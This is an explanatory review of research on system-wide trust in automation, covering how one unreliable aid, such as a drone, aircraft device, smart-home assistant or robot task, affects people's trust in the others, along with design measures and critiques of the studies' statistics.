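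Jackson varied whether a drone was 60% or 90% reliable and whether its errors were false alarms or misses. People trusted and used a perfectly reliable drone less when a low-reliability drone was present. This supports the earlier finding of pull-down, using a different task and measuring both trust and behaviour. Under the pooling formula, a 60% reliable drone should lower trust in the perfectly reliable drone four times as much as a 90% reliable one would, because the gap in reliability is 40 percentage points instead of 10.

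Professional operators may respond differently from the students who took part in much of this research. According to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, experienced fighter pilots did not trust reliable drones significantly less when another drone in the same system was unreliable.

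## How far does a loss of trust reach?

The devices on a passenger aircraft have much less in common than the aids in the gauge experiments. Researchers have used surveys to test whether passengers who hear that one device has failed also trust the others less. The loss of trust spread well beyond the failed device, even to the airline's chief executive.

### Passengers and the oxygen masks

Winter, Rice and Reid (2014), in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust in Aircraft*, asked 98 people from European countries to imagine a four-hour flight. In one version, an alarm sounds and the oxygen masks drop. The pilot then explains that the automation operating the masks has failed and that there is no emergency. In the control version, nothing goes wrong. Both groups rated their trust in the automation that operates the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing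 gear and the seat video screen, on a scale from −3 to +3.

People who read about the failure gave lower ratings on average (p = 0.003, meaning a gap this large would arise about three times in 1,000 if the failure made no difference). Winter and colleagues report that trust in most of the other devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks, which would be close to complete pooling.

Rice and colleagues gave the same scenario to 94 Americans. They also asked 120 Americans to imagine driving a rental car whose low-fuel light comes on when the tank is almost full, and to rate the light, the cruise control, the backup camera, the power steering and the antilock brakes. Trust was again lower after the failure in both scenarios. The failure accounted for about 37% of the variation in people's average ratings for the aircraft and 33% for the car, compared with 9% in the European survey.

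### Did trust in the working devices fall?

These averages include the device that failed, so they do not prove that distrust spread. Suppose people in the control group give all five devices a 2, and people who read about the failure give the masks a −2 and the other four devices a 2. The average falls from 2 to 1.2, although trust in the working devices is unchanged. Statisticians call a difference in the overall average a main effect. They test for an interaction to find out whether trust fell by different amounts for different devices.

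The European survey found a main effect, but the interaction was not quite significant (p = 0.066). This is consistent with trust falling by a similar amount for every device, though a sample of 98 people may be too small to detect moderate differences. Both American surveys found a strong interaction, so the amount of trust lost clearly depended on the device.

Rice and colleagues concluded that distrust spread to the working devices, but they did not test those devices separately. Their published statistics do imply some spread. If only the failed device had lost trust, the test statistic for the interaction should have been at least as large as the one for the main effect, but it was smaller in both surveys.

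The same statistics allow a rough estimate of how much trust the four working devices lost. If they lost equal amounts, and one person's ratings of any two devices correlated at 0.5, then each lost about a quarter as much trust as the failed device, in both the aircraft and the car. Under this reference's pooling formula, that ratio corresponds to a pooling weight of about 0.6. A higher correlation between the ratings would raise the estimate. The American results therefore look more like partial pooling than the single level of trust that the European results suggest.

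In a later survey, *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice (2016) avoided the problem by leaving out the failed device. They gave the oxygen-mask scenario to 392 people, half American and half Indian, and averaged participants' trust in the other four devices separately from their trust in five airline employees. Trust was still lower after the failure, which accounted for about 18% of the variation between participants. This is better evidence of pull-down among passengers than either earlier paper provides.

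### From machines to people, and back

Mehta and Rice's survey measured trust in the pilot, the co-pilot, the flight attendants, the mechanics and the airline's chief executive. Participants who read about the failure trusted them less, even though none of them had dropped the masks. Mehta and Rice suggest that passengers may hold the chief executive responsible for the airline's safety culture.

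Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2019), in *Does a SWT Reverse Contagion Effect Exist from Humans to Automation?*, tested the opposite route with 199 Americans and 201 Indians. In their scenario, the aircraft descends unexpectedly, and the pilot admits making an error and promises to correct it. Participants rated the same five devices and a similar list of staff, with a maintenance manager in place of the mechanics. The pilot's error lowered trust in both the other staff and the automation.

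The table shows how strongly each failure was related to trust, excluding trust in the failed device or person. A correlation of −0.5 means the two groups' average ratings were a little more than one standard deviation apart, and −0.25 means they were about half a standard deviation apart.

| What failed | Trust in | Americans | Indians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen masks | The other four devices | −0.52 | −0.35 |
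| Oxygen masks | Five members of staff | −0.44 | −0.32 |
| Pilot | The other four members of staff | −0.55 | −0.36 |
| Pilot | Five devices | −0.48 | −0.26 |

In every comparison, the link was somewhat weaker when distrust spread from machines to people or from people to machines. In both papers, the fall in trust also differed significantly between staff and devices, so passengers seem to have distinguished between the two while losing trust in both. The difference was small compared with the overall loss, so whether something belonged to the flight seems to have mattered more than whether it was a machine or a person.

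Trust in automation fell after participants read about the pilot's error, although a contrast effect could have led them to trust the autopilot more. Mehta and colleagues call this drop their most significant finding and infer that passengers are not ready for more automated aircraft. That inference goes further than the data, because participants rated the devices on a crewed flight and did not choose between a human pilot and an automated one. They also could not check whether the autopilot had contributed to the descent.

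Americans reacted more strongly than Indians in both surveys. The researchers attribute this to culture, citing an index of individualism on which the United States scores 91 and India 48, but they did not measure individualism in their participants. In the oxygen-mask survey, Americans gave higher ratings than Indians when nothing failed and lower ratings when the masks failed. The same pattern would appear if Americans simply used the ends of the rating scale more.

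### Do bad feelings explain the loss?

To find out which people lose the most trust, Rice and colleagues tested 12 possible predictors in the aircraft scenario, including age, gender, income, education, fear of flying and knowledge of automated devices. For the car scenario, they added two questions about driving. In both scenarios, the only significant predictor was how negatively people said they feel when automated devices fail. It accounted for 21% of the variation in how much trust people lost in the working aircraft devices and 18% in the working car devices.

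This answer predicted loss of trust in the failed device almost as well, at 16% for the aircraft and 15% for the car, so it may identify people who lose a lot of trust in general rather than people whose distrust spreads further than other people's.

The loss score may not measure a loss of trust. Each participant gave only one set of ratings, so Rice and colleagues calculated a person's loss by subtracting that person's rating from the control group's average. That average is the same for everyone, so a large "loss" is just a low rating. Someone who hates it when machines fail might have given the autopilot a low rating before any masks dropped. Checking whether hating machine failures also predicted low ratings in the control group would help to settle this.

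Rice and colleagues also conclude that age, gender and the other characteristics do not affect who is susceptible, but their samples were too small to show this. Only 49 people read about the aircraft failure, and in a group of that size a correlation weaker than about 0.28 would not be statistically significant.

Mehta and Rice measured emotion differently, by asking people how they felt about the scenario itself. On the scale from −3 to +3, Americans averaged 1.16 when nothing went wrong and −1.30 when the masks dropped. Indians averaged 1.03 and −0.51. They then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between the failure and trust these feelings explain. Multiplying their coefficients gives a share of about three quarters for Americans' trust in the other devices and about half for Indians'. In the survey about the pilot's error, the shares were about 94% and 78%.

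Mehta and colleagues infer that participants responded emotionally rather than logically. The analysis cannot show that, because the researchers did not change anyone's feelings independently of the failure. A passenger might reason that an airline with faulty masks probably has other faults, and feel worse as a result. Reasoning would then have caused both the bad feelings and the low trust, but the statistics could be the same.

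The control scenario also makes it hard to separate the effect of device failure from the effect of fear. The group that read about the masks imagined a failed device, but also a frightening moment that the control scenario lacked. Fear alone could lower ratings of everything on board. Trust in automation also fell after a pilot's mistake, when no device had failed, which fits this explanation. A scenario with heavy turbulence and no fault would help to separate the two effects.

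### Where does the system end?

None of these surveys showed where the loss of trust stops, partly because participants rated only things in the same flight or the same car. Passengers did not rate another airline's autopilot, and drivers did not rate their own car's brakes. If trust in those had also fallen, the cause would probably be a general bad mood or distrust of all automation, whereas unchanged trust would suggest that people treat one flight or one car as a single system.

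Research on trust between people suggests that a shared name may be enough for distrust of one party to spread to another. *Once bitten, twice shy* (Chou, Myung and Hsu, 2022) reports six studies of people who saw someone betray another's trust. These people were less willing to trust a newcomer from the betrayer's group, even though the connection was only nominal. An airline's brand could connect its devices in the same way, but the parallel is loose because a betrayal, unlike a faulty oxygen mask, is a moral offence.

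In a robot swarm, each robot coordinates its movements with those of its nearest neighbours, so the members are connected by design. In an online study, *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024) showed people swarms with different degrees of degradation among their members. The more degraded the swarm was, the less people intended to depend on it, even after the researchers adjusted for how well it acquired targets. People also judged that more degraded swarms explored terrain less efficiently and acquired fewer targets.

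Capiola and colleagues read this as support for system-wide trust. But they mainly measured trust in the whole swarm, so the result does not establish that people trusted the undamaged robots less. Some caution about the whole swarm may also make sense, because a swarm that has lost several robots can still find its targets but have less spare capacity if more fail. The researchers recommend that designers display both the swarm's performance and the condition of its members, so that people neither abandon a swarm that still works nor trust one that is performing badly.

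One experiment did find a limit to how far a loss of trust spreads, though its results are unreliable. In *The effectiveness of system-wide trust repair strategies* (Atchley, 2023), people supervised three automated tasks that differed in appearance and function. When the automation for a task involving animals became less reliable, trust fell for that task alone. Atchley warns that coding errors in another task, which used dials, compromised the findings, but still advises designers to watch for a loss of trust spreading between tasks with similar functions.

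That advice fits the milk plant, where operators kept their distrust of one machine from reaching others that did different jobs. It fits the passenger surveys less well, because trust fell in both flaps and video screens, which have little in common. Plant operators and Atchley's participants could watch each machine work, while passengers knew nothing about any device except the one that failed, and this may be an important difference. People without a separate record for each device have to judge it by the devices around it. No experiment has varied both the similarity of the devices and the amount people know about them. *Trust in systems* (Atchley, Barr and colleagues, 2024), a review of inconsistencies and open questions in research on trust, discusses contagion.

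### Would a careful passenger lose trust too?

Winter and colleagues call it somewhat illogical for passengers to assume that the failed device is related to the others. But the devices on one aircraft are not fully independent, because they share a maintenance crew, an owner and often a manufacturer. Similarly, the low-fuel light in a rental car shares a battery and wiring with other devices, and a company that rents out a car with a broken light may also have neglected the brakes.

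An example with invented numbers illustrates how much trust a careful passenger should lose. Suppose that 10% of aircraft are poorly maintained and any given fault is ten times as likely on those. After the oxygen masks drop by mistake, the chance that this aircraft is poorly maintained rises from 10% to about 53%. If landing gear fails once in a million flights on a well-maintained aircraft, the passenger's estimate for this aircraft should rise from 1.9 to about 5.7 failures per million. The estimated risk has tripled, but the landing gear is still almost certain to work.

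Some loss of trust is therefore reasonable, and the surveys cannot show whether participants lost too much. A rating of −1 does not correspond to any particular failure rate, and an imaginary aircraft, unlike the aids in the gauge experiments, has no true reliability to compare with the ratings. The surveys show that distrust can spread to other parts of a flight, but they are weaker evidence than the gauge experiments that it does so without good reason.

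The ratings also do not measure behaviour. A passenger in mid-flight can do nothing about the flaps, so the most obvious practical consequence of losing trust would be choosing another airline next time. Winter and colleagues raise that possibility but did not measure bookings or any other choice. Some participants in the surveys of Americans and Indians may never have flown. Rice and colleagues expect behaviour to follow the ratings because researchers first found system-wide trust in behavioural experiments. However, those experiments tested people who operated the aids themselves, and the Army aviators' trust ratings did not predict their use of automation.

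Rice and colleagues worry most about pilots, who might stop using reliable systems in an emergency because an unrelated one has failed, but their samples included no pilots. The fighter pilots in the drone study showed no such spread of distrust, though Joseph Lyons, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that others should repeat the study in different settings.

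## Can design make people judge each aid separately?

Designers can try to keep distrust from spreading by making aids look different, telling people how reliable each one is, or giving each its own voice. In experiments, reliability information helped people tell a faulty drone from good ones, but they still seemed to trust the good ones less than they should have. Making aids look different had no clear effect. Separate voices changed people's trust ratings, but the change is easy to mistake for evidence that the voices kept distrust from spreading.

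Each attempt also tests an explanation of why distrust spreads. Changing the aids' appearance should help if people judge them as a group because they look alike, and telling people more about each aid should help if they know too little to judge it separately.

### Aids that look different

Gestalt psychologists study why people see separate objects as one group, for example because the objects look alike or move together. Bean, Rice and Keller applied this idea to automated aids in *The effect of Gestalt psychology on the system-wide trust strategy in automation* (2011). According to Lopez and colleagues, participants in their flight simulation treated the aids as one system and performed worse with all of them, whatever each aid's reliability. This result does not show whether a different layout would stop people from treating the aids as one system.

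Kluck, Kohn and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2018, which Lopez and colleagues also describe. Participants identified targets with the help of four drones. The drones looked alike for half the participants and differed in colour, wing shape and size for the rest. Trust ratings and compliance suggested system-wide trust in both groups.

Lopez and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the differences but still saw each aircraft as just another drone. That is plausible, because the drones still had the same job in the same mission, and a large red drone and a small blue one can seem like members of one team. The experiment is therefore evidence against similar appearance being the main cause of pooling, but people may have seen the drones as a unit for other reasons.

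The study of fighter pilots included a similar test. Thirteen experienced pilots flew six simulated missions, four of which included an unreliable drone. On each mission they watched four drones for errors, reported unusual behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target. The researchers gave the drones different kinds of names and suggested that they had different capabilities. This had no clear effect on the pilots' trust, according to PsyPost.

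The pilots showed no significant pull-down in the first place, so there was little for the names and capabilities to prevent. Lyons also told PsyPost that the mission may not have given the pilots enough reason to use the differences between the drones. A better test would use participants who show pull-down and a task in which choosing the right kind of drone matters.

### Telling people which drone is faulty

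Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, tested what people do when they know how reliable each aid is. The team published a fuller account in 2023. Its results also appear in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023), which seems to report the same experiment. Shaw (2022) describes the method in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, a report to the US Air Force.

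In that experiment, 161 students each supervised four drones that flew to their targets without help. Software on each drone labelled the vehicle in a photograph as an enemy or a friend. The student could look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds before responding or accept the label without looking. For some students, all four drones were always right. For the others, the first drone was right only 70% of the time. In each group, some students were told every drone's accuracy in advance and received feedback after each response, while the rest received neither.

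Informed students with a faulty drone could tell it from the other three, trusting it much less and checking its labels more often. But they also gave the three perfect drones lower trust ratings, and checked them more often, than informed students whose drones were all perfect. The experimenters had told them that those three drones were always right, so a lack of information cannot fully explain the lower trust.

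The uninformed students gave all four drones similar trust ratings and checked them at similar rates, which looks like complete pooling but is not evidence of contagion. If the faulty drone had lowered trust in the others, uninformed students with a faulty drone should have trusted the good drones less than uninformed students whose drones were all perfect. Trust did not differ significantly between those two groups, most likely because few students realised how bad the faulty drone was.

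Information therefore exposed the fault, which gave students a reason for distrust that could spread, but it also helped them direct most of that distrust at the faulty drone. It had a clear benefit when all four drones were perfect, because students who knew this trusted the drones far more and checked them far less than those who did not. Informed students with a faulty drone were also more accurate than uninformed ones, though Shaw describes the gain as slight.

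It is harder to say how much distrust spread. The team's published test of pull-down compares the change in trust across all four drones, so it would give a significant result even if only the faulty drone had lost trust. The other statistics that de Visser and colleagues reproduce allow a rough estimate. If one student's ratings of any two drones correlated at 0.5, each perfect drone lost about an eighth as much trust as the faulty one, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.35 in the pooling formula. This estimate depends heavily on the correlation. At 0.3 the perfect drones would have lost almost no trust, and at 0.7 about a quarter as much as the faulty one.

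Students may have doubted what the experimenters told them, or they may have lost track of which drone had sent each photograph. Checking may also become a habit, so that someone who has to inspect one drone's photographs carefully starts inspecting every drone's. Habit could explain the extra checks on the perfect drones, but not the lower trust ratings.

De Visser and colleagues also trained students with practice scenarios, and report that feedback and training together produced the best checking rates and response times. People may therefore need practice in acting on reliability figures as well as the figures themselves. Some pull-down may remain even with this combination, since it was only the best of the methods tested.

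### Watching three displays equally

Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, used eye tracking to study how people divide their attention between aids. Each of the 96 participants monitored three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, under both high and low workload. Participants looked at all three displays about equally throughout the experiment. They also detected failures about equally well on all three.

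This was an inefficient way to look for errors. If each display handled 100 events, the three would make 30, 15 and 5 errors. The worst display would produce 60% of the errors but receive about a third of the attention. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that system-wide trust is the default for people who monitor several automated displays.

Equal attention may instead mean that participants had not learned how much the displays differed. They overlooked misses about 2.5 times as often as false alarms, and every overlooked error makes a display seem more reliable than it is. If they caught half of the errors on each display, the displays would seem 85%, 92.5% and 97.5% reliable, and the gap between the best and the worst would appear to be 12.5 points instead of 25. Participants who judged each display separately would then have less reason to favour one over another.

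The design also cannot distinguish pooling from poor resolution (separate judgements that differ too little). All participants saw the same three levels of reliability, so the researchers could not test whether attention to the 95% display depended on how reliable the other displays were. The finding is good evidence that people failed to adapt to differences between the aids, but weak evidence that a bad display changed how they treated a good one.

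### One voice or four in a smart home

Lopez and colleagues thought that visual differences might fail because they do not make aids seem like separate agents. They tried "humanness design", which gives a machine human features such as speech. Earlier research had found that people treat several voices from one computer as different speakers. If each room in a house had an assistant with its own name and voice, people might blame only the one that made mistakes.

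In a simulated phone app, 82 students set the lights in a house to the brightness levels on a list, either by moving a slider or by handing the room to an assistant. Half of the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had a different assistant for each room. After each round, the assistant said whether it had set the lights correctly, but only for rooms the student had handed over.

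The living-room automation fell to 60% reliability after the first 12 of 60 rounds, while the automation in the other rooms stayed perfect. Students rated their trust in each room's automation after round 12 and again at the end. The table gives the average trust ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the share of rounds in which students used the automation. Each cell shows the figure for the first 12 rounds, then the figure for the next 48.

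| Room | Trust, one voice | Trust, four voices | Use, one voice | Use, four voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (faulty) | 47, then 21 | 45, then 24 | 35%, then 28% | 35%, then 22% |
| Bedroom | 45, then 68 | 46, then 42 | 35%, then 51% | 38%, then 35% |
| Kitchen | 46, then 65 | 45, then 43 | 34%, then 52% | 36%, then 35% |
| Dining room | 46, then 63 | 44, then 41 | 34%, then 50% | 35%, then 34% |

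Lopez and colleagues call the four-voice result component-specific trust, because only trust in the living room changed significantly. They call the one-voice result system-wide trust, but that term does not indicate the direction of the change. Trust in the three perfect rooms rose by 18 to 23 points, which is a contrast effect.

When one of four perfect aids becomes 60% reliable, the group's average reliability drops from 100% to 90%, so trust in the bedroom aid would have fallen by 10 points if people had judged the four aids entirely as a group. The faulty aid did not lower trust in the others when all four shared one voice, so the experiment does not show that separate voices prevent such a loss of trust.

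Lopez and colleagues cite a similar contrast in a 2008 study by Ross, in which people doing a military target-identification task considered a reliable aid more trustworthy once it was paired with an unreliable one. Contagion in that study also differed between pairs of people and pairs of machines that lacked human features. A single voice may encourage comparison, because an assistant's repeated failures in the living room make its work in the bedroom look better. With four voices, students had no single assistant to compare across rooms. Neither study establishes that contrast works this way.

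### Was the rise in trust only a late correction?

The later rise may have been only a calibration effect if the students' first ratings were too low. When they gave those ratings, they had seen little of the assistants' work. They used the automation in about a third of the first 12 rounds, so the average student had heard about four successful reports for each room. They also needed little help, since they rated their confidence in doing the task alone at about 92 out of 100.

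Lopez and colleagues consider this explanation but prefer their own, because trust in the other rooms changed while the reliability of those rooms did not. That pattern does not rule out a correction, since people who start with too little trust in a reliable aid should trust it more after seeing it succeed, even if its reliability stays the same.

A better objection to the calibration account comes from the students who heard four voices. They also went through 48 more rounds in which three rooms worked perfectly, but their trust in those rooms did not rise.

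Differences in use may explain the trust ratings. In the last 48 rounds, students with one voice used the automation in the perfect rooms about half of the time, compared with about 35% for students with four voices. They would have heard about 24 successful reports per room instead of about 17. The number of voices had no statistically significant effect on use, and Lopez and colleagues conclude that differences in exposure do not explain the trust ratings. But a real difference may not reach significance in a study of this size, and use differed in the same direction as trust. Alternatively, the rise in trust may have come first and led students to use the assistants more.

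The experiment needed a control group whose assistants all worked perfectly for the full 60 rounds. If trust in the bedroom assistant rose just as much in that group, the living room assistant's failure would not be the cause. If it rose less, the failure probably made the bedroom assistant look better by comparison. Some control participants should hear one voice and others four, because the number of voices could affect how quickly people correct a low rating.

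The four-voice result is also weaker evidence for component-specific trust than it appears. Average trust in the perfect rooms fell by 2 to 4 points, which was not significant. Complete pooling would produce a 10-point fall if ratings moved point for point with reliability, but the groups were so small, and ratings varied so much between students, that even a fall of that size could easily have gone undetected.

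### Why do some studies find contagion and others not?

Most studies of several aids report system-wide trust, but the milk-plant experiments, the fighter-pilot study and a few others do not. Lopez and Pak reviewed this literature in *Does One Bad Machine Spoil the Bunch?* (2020). The explanations that Lopez and colleagues draw from it include how freely people can choose when to use the aids and how long they work with them. The other main candidates are that people see the aids as a unit and that they have too little evidence about each one.

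Researchers have tested the idea of a perceived unit most directly by changing how aids look, what they are called and how they sound. System-wide trust persisted when aids had different colours and shapes. The smart-home voices affected ratings, but the effect was on a contrast or a late correction. In the passenger surveys, belonging to the same flight seemed to matter more than similarity, but no drone or smart-home experiment varied whether the aids belonged together.

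Whether people judge each aid separately may also depend on how much freedom they have to choose. Someone with a second task or a tight time limit may, in practice, have to depend on every aid or apply one rule to all of them. Lopez and colleagues point out that studies reporting system-wide trust often put people in this position, while the smart home study had no time limit and no penalty for mistakes. They suggest that people with little freedom can only pool, and that more freedom also makes it possible to judge each aid separately.

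Several results are hard to reconcile with that account. Pooling continued when Rice and Geels removed the second task from their gauge experiment. Passengers filling in a survey, who had no other task, also showed pull-down. The fighter pilots had a demanding mission but showed no significant pull-down. A heavy workload therefore seems neither necessary for distrust to spread nor always sufficient, though it could still make pooling more likely.

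Foroughi and colleagues varied workload within one experiment. Participants detected fewer failures when the workload was high, but that could happen even if they divided their trust in the same way. The smart-home experiment gave everyone the same freedom, so it did not test the explanation either. To test it directly, researchers could let some participants do each task by hand, require others to use the aids, and compare how far trust in the good aids falls when one aid fails.

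A pattern across studies suggests that long practice may help people judge each aid separately. Lopez and colleagues count only three studies of several aids that lasted for multiple days, and these are among the few to find component-specific trust. But all three used a simulated process plant, so other features of that task could explain the result. One of them, by Lewandowsky and colleagues, could not test for spread between machines. Lopez and colleagues describe the effect of exposure as untested.

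The fighter pilots had many hours of flying experience, but each made only 24 observations of drones in the simulation. If experience protected them from pull-down, the protection probably came from a general skill in judging aircraft rather than long experience with each drone. An experiment could separate the two by giving pilots and novices the same amount of practice with the same drones, then giving some people in both groups much more.

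People may judge aids together because they have too little evidence about each one. This explanation has the clearest experimental support, although it is incomplete. In *An Expansion of System Wide Trust Theory Using in-Vehicle Automation*, Blair, Sandry and Rice (2012) gave people only limited information about the reliability of one device in a car. That device's reliability affected how reliable people thought other devices were and how much they trusted them.

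Pull-down persisted even when the drone supervisors knew each drone's accuracy and received feedback on every response, so lack of evidence does not fully explain it. Information had also failed to stop the pooling in Rice and Geels's experiment. It seems to reduce confusion about which aid is faulty without fully protecting trust in the others.

Researchers have directly tested appearance and information, but not yet freedom to choose or length of practice. They have varied workload without isolating its effect on pooling. The best-supported design measure is to show people each aid's accuracy and give them practice in using it, since new colours or names alone have not made a measurable difference.

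### When should people treat the aids as one?

Shaw notes that component-specific trust may be the more accurate strategy only when the parts of a system have different functions. Four drones of the same model, for example, might share a fault in their recognition software.

Suppose an operator thinks there is a 30% chance that one drone's errors come from a fault in software that all the drones share, and that this fault makes any drone right only 70% of the time. A drone without the fault is always right. The operator should then expect each of the other drones to be right 91% of the time. If one of them identifies ten targets correctly, the chance that it has the fault drops to about 1%, and the operator should trust it almost fully again. It makes sense to distrust the other drones at first, but the distrust of any one drone should not last once the operator has checked its work and found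 it correct.

Designers could help by showing how accurate each aid is and which aids share software, sensors or power. They could also distinguish a fault in one drone's camera, which leaves the others unaffected, from one in the recognition software, which may affect them all. Giving every drone its own name and colour could mislead people by making drones with the same fault seem independent.

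If a plant is safe only when every machine works, an operator can shut them all down after one fails and still trust the others to do their own jobs. A researcher who recorded only which machines the operator used could mistake this for complete pooling. A designer can make such a plant safer with a clear shutdown rule, without misleading operators into thinking the working machines are unreliable.

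## Does trust spread as readily as distrust?

Trust can spread between aids, but researchers have tested this far less often than the spread of distrust. One large experiment with pairs of aids found that trust in one aid somewhat raised people's ratings of the other, but it found no such effect on their behaviour. In experiments where one robot did several tasks, a success at one task also raised people's trust in the robot to do similar tasks.

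### What would count as pull-up?

Evidence of pull-up would be greater trust in a faulty aid when it works beside reliable aids than when it works alone or beside other faulty ones. The comparison with a lone aid is cleaner, because other faulty aids may themselves lower trust in the aid, which would make reliable aids seem to raise trust more than they do.

Few of the experiments in earlier sections allow either comparison, because their control groups usually had no faulty aid. In the eight-gauge experiment and the one in which 161 students supervised four drones, the aids alongside the faulty one were always perfect. Everyone in the eye-tracking study monitored the same three displays. In the smart home study, failures occurred only in the living room.

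### Pairs of weak and strong aids

Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, made the comparison with unreliable neighbouring aids. In the last of four experiments, students watched two video feeds at once, which they believed came from ground robots searching an office building. They had to say whether each clip showed a terrorist, an unconscious civilian, a bomb or an empty room. Each feed had its own aid, which recommended an answer that the student could accept or ignore. The session lasted about ten minutes, with 60 clips on each feed.

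Some students had two weak aids (75% reliable, or 15 errors each in 60 clips), some had two strong aids (95% reliable, or three errors each), and some had one of each. Nobody told them how reliable the aids were. Ross chose the two levels after an earlier experiment in which students working without help did better than the weak aid and worse than the strong one.

Ross also varied what students believed the aids were. Some thought the recommendations came from two people who had done the task before, others from two robots of the same type, and others from two robots of different types. This made nine groups of about 33 students each, and a tenth group worked without aids. At the end, students rated their overall trust in each aid from 1 to 9. The table gives the averages.

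| What students believed the aids were | Weak aid, weak partner | Weak aid, strong partner | Strong aid, strong partner | Strong aid, weak partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 5.40 | 6.30 | 6.65 | 7.21 |
| Two robots of different types | 5.71 | 6.15 | 7.34 | 6.64 |
| Two robots of the same type | 5.63 | 5.67 | 7.21 | 6.63 |
| All groups combined | 5.59 | 6.03 | 7.07 | 6.84 |

Across all groups, trust in a weak aid was 0.44 points higher when its partner was strong. This is direct but not strong evidence of pull-up. Ross used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction, and found p = 0.04. A two-tailed test would give about 0.09. Trust in a strong aid was 0.23 points lower when its partner was weak, but this difference was not significant.

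Students' agreement with the aids followed a different pattern from their ratings. They agreed with a weak aid about 77% of the time whether its partner was weak or strong. They agreed with a strong aid 85% of the time when its partner was also strong and 83% when its partner was weak, a small but significant drop. Ratings, by contrast, rose for a weak aid with a strong partner but did not clearly fall for a strong aid with a weak partner.

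Ross suggests that timing may explain the mismatch. Students rated the aids once, from memory, but decided whether to agree with them clip by clip. A student who had just seen the weak aid make a mistake might question the strong aid's next recommendation, yet remember both aids fairly favorably at the end. Students may also have forgotten which aid made which errors, which would bring the two ratings closer together even if nobody had reasoned that a strong aid made a weak one more trustworthy.

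Ross concluded that the upward effect on ratings was much stronger than the downward one, but the difference between a 0.44-point rise and a 0.23-point fall is well within what chance could produce. The larger rise also depends heavily on the students who thought they were working with people. In the two robot groups, the weak aid's rating rose by an average of only 0.24 points, while the strong aid's fell by 0.64. Only the fall is larger than chance would easily explain. For aids that people believed to be machines, this experiment therefore gives better evidence of the downward effect than of the upward one.

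### Did strong aids gain from weak partners?

Lopez and colleagues cite a contrast effect from Ross's dissertation, in which students trusted a strong aid more when its partner was weak. The effect appeared only among students who believed the aids were people. They rated the strong aid 7.21 when its partner was weak and 6.65 when its partner was strong. Ross treats this difference as significant in her discussion, but the test in her results gives p = 0.16.

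The comparison group may also explain the gain. Students who thought they had two strong human partners gave them an average of 6.65, while those with two strong robots gave averages of 7.21 and 7.34. So the 7.21 for a strong human partner paired with a weak one is typical for a strong aid, and the 6.65 is unusually low. Some students also found the two "people" strangely alike, because Ross had made both pictures by blending many faces, which may have affected their answers.

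Students' behaviour did not show a gain either, since they agreed with the strong human partner less often when the other partner was weak. Ross took the ratings to mean that a good performer benefits from working beside a poor one, but that conclusion would need more reliable evidence.

### When a robot succeeds at one task

Trust can also spread between the tasks of a single machine. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* with 32 people recruited on a university campus. In one part of the study, participants watched a household robot pick up objects or move around a room. In another, they sat in a virtual car that parked itself or drove through junctions and roundabouts.

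Participants first sorted 12 tasks by category and difficulty. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the robot to do three of those tasks. Next they watched it attempt two other tasks, both of the same category and difficulty, and either succeed at both or fail at both. Finally, they rated their trust for the three original tasks again. One of the three matched the demonstrations in category and difficulty, another differed in difficulty, and the third differed in category.

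Success and failure both affect trust in other tasks, mainly similar ones. After the household demonstrations, trust in tasks of the same category differed by an average of only 0.28 points from trust in the task participants had watched, compared with 1.78 points for tasks in the other category. Participants' explanations fitted this pattern. One trusted the robot to pick up a can of chips because the can was shaped like the bottle the robot had just picked up. Another distrusted the robot because the new task was so similar to the two it had failed.

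Soh and colleagues also report a smaller change in trust for the other category. This finding is weaker than it looks because their measure ignores the direction of a change. A rise from 4 to 5 and a fall from 5 to 4 both count as 1, so the average change would be above zero even if people merely answered a little differently the second time. The larger change for similar tasks is harder to dismiss, since random differences between answers should affect both categories equally.

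After seeing the robot succeed, people also extended their trust more readily from a hard task to easier ones than from an easy task to harder ones. In the driving tasks, trust in an easier task differed from trust in the demonstrated one by 1.25 points, compared with 2.43 points for a harder task. Some of this gap might have existed without any demonstration, because people expect hard tasks to go wrong more often. After a failure, distrust seemed to spread the other way, from easy tasks to harder ones, but that result was not significant.

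These experiments do not establish whether success or failure spreads further. They also tested only one robot, which used the same arm, camera and software for every task, so success at one task was evidence about the others. That would not be true of two independent aids. The participants watched only two demonstrations and had nothing to lose if the robot failed.

### A model of how trust spreads between tasks

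Soh and colleagues built models that predict how much a person will trust a robot with a task they have not seen it attempt. The models use the words that describe each task to measure how similar tasks are, so picking up a lemon is close to picking up an apple and far from following a person. A success raises trust in the robot for that task and, to a lesser degree, for similar tasks, and a failure lowers trust in the same way.

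In one version, similarity depends on the distance *d* between two tasks, after the model has learned which differences matter to people:

similarity = exp(−*d*²)

Similarity is 1 for identical tasks and falls to 0.78 at a distance of 0.5, 0.37 at 1, and 0.02 at 2. It works like a pooling weight that differs for every pair of tasks, instead of one weight for the whole group. A second version uses a neural network to learn from data how trust changes, and a third combines the two. All three predicted trust in new tasks better than earlier models, which used a single level of trust for everything a robot does.

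Similarity alone cannot explain why trust spreads more easily from hard tasks to easy ones after a success than the other way around, since two tasks are equally similar in both directions. The researchers therefore also added people's starting beliefs to the model. If people begin by doubting that the robot can do a hard task, a success at an easy one is less likely to convince them that it can.

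People also consider more than a robot's record when they decide whether to give it a new task. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019) describes simulated choices in which people's decisions depended on their overall trust in the robot and their estimates of its capability and intention. A success is clear evidence of a robot's capability but may be weak evidence of its intention, which could limit how far trust spreads.

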